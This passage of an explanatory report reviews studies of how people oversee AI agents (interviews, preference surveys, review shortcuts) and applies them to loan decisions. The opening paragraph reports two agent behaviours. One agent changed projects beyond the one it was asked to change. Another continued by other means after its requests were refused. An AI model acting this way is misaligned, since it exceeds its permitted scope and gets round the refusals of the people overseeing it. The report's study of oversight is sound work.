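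Limiting an agent's access doesn't guarantee that it will stick to its task. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether what it did next respected his refusals. A lender could have the same problem if an officer refused to let an agent open an applicant's tax records and the agent then found her income in her emails. The officer needs a way to forbid the purpose, finding her income, as well as the single action of opening the records.

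When people decide how closely to oversee an agent, whether its action reaches other people may matter more than the stakes of the task. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers considered the assignment more serious. The agent only recommended a file, which the students could check before submitting, but it sent the email directly. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have stopped for a review first.

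The study had only 20 students and five tasks, so it can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of having an audience. The students also rated the email as the least successful task, which may explain part of their unease. Still, the result suggests a low-effort arrangement for a lender, in which the agent drafts letters freely but an officer must approve each one before it goes out.

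### Checking that is good enough

The interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* followed the work from beginning to end. In July and August 2025 the researchers, all at Microsoft, spoke to 17 experienced users of software agents, 12 of them at the same company. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task
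- agreeing a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result

They put a lot of effort into planning because it left them less to correct later. They rarely watched the agent at work, probably because each piece of work was small and finished quickly. In the later survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary. Agents had taken on longer tasks by then, but the two groups also answered different questions, so it isn't clear that habits changed.

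Most of the discussion was about the final review. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many took shortcuts, such as checking the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it, accepting code that passed its tests, or skimming the changes for anything odd.

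The safety of a shortcut depends on what it replaces. Tests can catch errors that a tired reader would miss, if somebody has checked that they cover the right cases. A plan is weaker evidence because the agent may depart from it. The riskiest habit was trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer who had never used a particular software library said he usually had to trust the model about it. A reviewer in that position is unlikely to catch an error, so his approval adds little protection. A loan officer who doesn't understand farm accounts has the same problem when she approves a farmer's loan, and should pass the file to someone who does.

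### Releasing control in stages

Outside software companies, tests and rules play a larger part. Three research teams interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One practitioner, a consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies, wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

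He had also once seen engineers grow confident in a vehicle and give it more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and its emergency shutdown had to stop it. His approach matches the principle that an agent should earn its autonomy, and usefully adds a new test for each increase in autonomy.

Some reliability targets are too strict to verify through operating experience alone. An architect of driver-assistance systems was aiming for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. By the statistical rule for error-free records, his company would need about 300 million hours without a failure to show it had met this target. A fleet of 10,000 cars running day and night would need more than three years to drive that many hours. He said the industry does not yet have the methods to prove such systems trustworthy.

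In one defence practitioner's country, the law makes a person responsible for lethal decisions. He said this law, rather than the technology, is the binding limit on using AI for them, but that it would change quickly in an active conflict. If he is right, legal requirements for human control may weaken when there is most pressure to act fast.

The company-wide mandate on human oversight came from a retail bank, where the user approves the AI's suggestions. A development lead at a supplier of airline crew-planning software put more weight on continually measuring results. He said airlines have long relied on planning software whose workings they can't see. He found AI most useful for handling disruptions, where feedback comes within seconds, and least useful for monthly plans. Lending is more like monthly planning, since a lender may wait months to learn of a default.

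### Preferences since 2019

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) was an early attempt to map such preferences across many kinds of task. Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 responses from Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each respondent considered one of 100 tasks and chose between no AI, a person leading with AI's help, AI leading with a person's help, and full automation.

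People most often chose to have a person lead with AI's help. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), scheduling a business meeting averaged 3.0, reading a bedtime story to one's child 1.8 and serving on a jury 1.4. No task reached 3.5, the average at which the researchers counted an overall preference for full automation. These averages are rough because each comes from about five people.

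Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with the choice, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. The researchers found no reliable link with risk, which included how much harm a failure would cause. The bedtime story helps explain this, because little can go wrong but many parents want to read it themselves.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. The average answer favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, mostly because it would free time for more valuable work, but the average reached "a lot" or higher for only about 7% of tasks. In 45.2% of occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership with AI. That question asked how much collaboration each task would need, so the answers mix what workers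 want with what they think AI can do.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had already used AI. Each judged nine of 45 possible uses. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or professional work. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, while those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less. Many said in their own words that they would let AI do much of a task as long as they stayed involved or had the final say.

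These surveys used different questions and samples, so they can't measure a trend, but they suggest that people now accept more AI involvement than they did. Lubars and Tan's respondents mostly wanted help with work they would do themselves, while many people in the 2026 surveys would let AI do the work if they could approve it. Few people in any of the surveys wanted full automation for most tasks.

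### What people say and what they do

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. When Anthropic inserted a clearly dangerous command into paid testers' work, only 13.6% refused it. The gap is large, although these were different people in different circumstances. Most survey respondents also said they would never give an agent personal information, yet people in Yan's experiment who had chosen to be asked about private data approved most requests to read it. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which code reviewers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions.

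Workers' preferences also matter less once their employer has made the choice. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that preference studies mostly cover what workers want AI to do, but workers have to work with the authority and accountability they have under their employer's system. One developer in the 2025 interviews used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't think he could choose its model.

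Most of the detailed evidence comes from software workers, who have unusually good ways to recover from mistakes. They can run code in isolation, test it and restore an earlier version. A loan officer can't test a refusal before sending it, and a reversal may come too late for the applicant. Developers' willingness to let an agent act before they check its work is therefore a poor guide for lending.

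### Which of the four views people follow

Practitioners' habits are closest to the view that the size of the possible harm should determine the choice. When they ask whether an action deletes something or exposes private data, they are using a method close to the one Singapore recommends for agents. But they apply it mainly to single actions. For whole tasks, trust and attachment to the work seem to matter more than possible harm, since neither the importance of a task at Microsoft nor the risk in Lubars and Tan's survey reliably predicted the choice.

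Practitioners often rely on trust rather than measured accuracy. About a third of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues watch an agent less once it has proved reliable, but after 20 good results in a row, an agent could still be failing about one time in seven. Neither that study nor the 2025 interviews describe anyone who had measured how many of an agent's mistakes they catch. Without that figure, a developer who insists on sign-off can't know whether sign-off makes the work more accurate.

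Many developers also value human work in itself, though usually for the sake of the person doing it. A developer who keeps design work because she enjoys it has a good reason, but a different one from an applicant's claim to a hearing. The people affected by the work are mostly missing from these studies. When a developer decides whether an agent may read a customer database, the customers have no say. The bank's policy and the defence law come closer to the institutional view, because they don't leave the choice to whoever is using the system.

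A deadline can override all of these considerations. One interviewee said he had three hours to deliver some work, so he decided not to read any of the code. He tested it, found that it worked and shipped it. In the same study, 42.1% of survey respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

The threshold rule justifies some of this, because an officer's time is worth more in a busy week. In the earlier example, doubling the cost of a review to €16 lowers the confidence threshold for review from 88% to 84%. But an application at 60% confidence still needs a review unless the review costs more than €64, so reading nothing goes much further than the rule allows. A lender that lets officers decide how closely to check will probably get the least checking in its busiest weeks, so it should decide in advance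 which files can go through unread when the queue grows.
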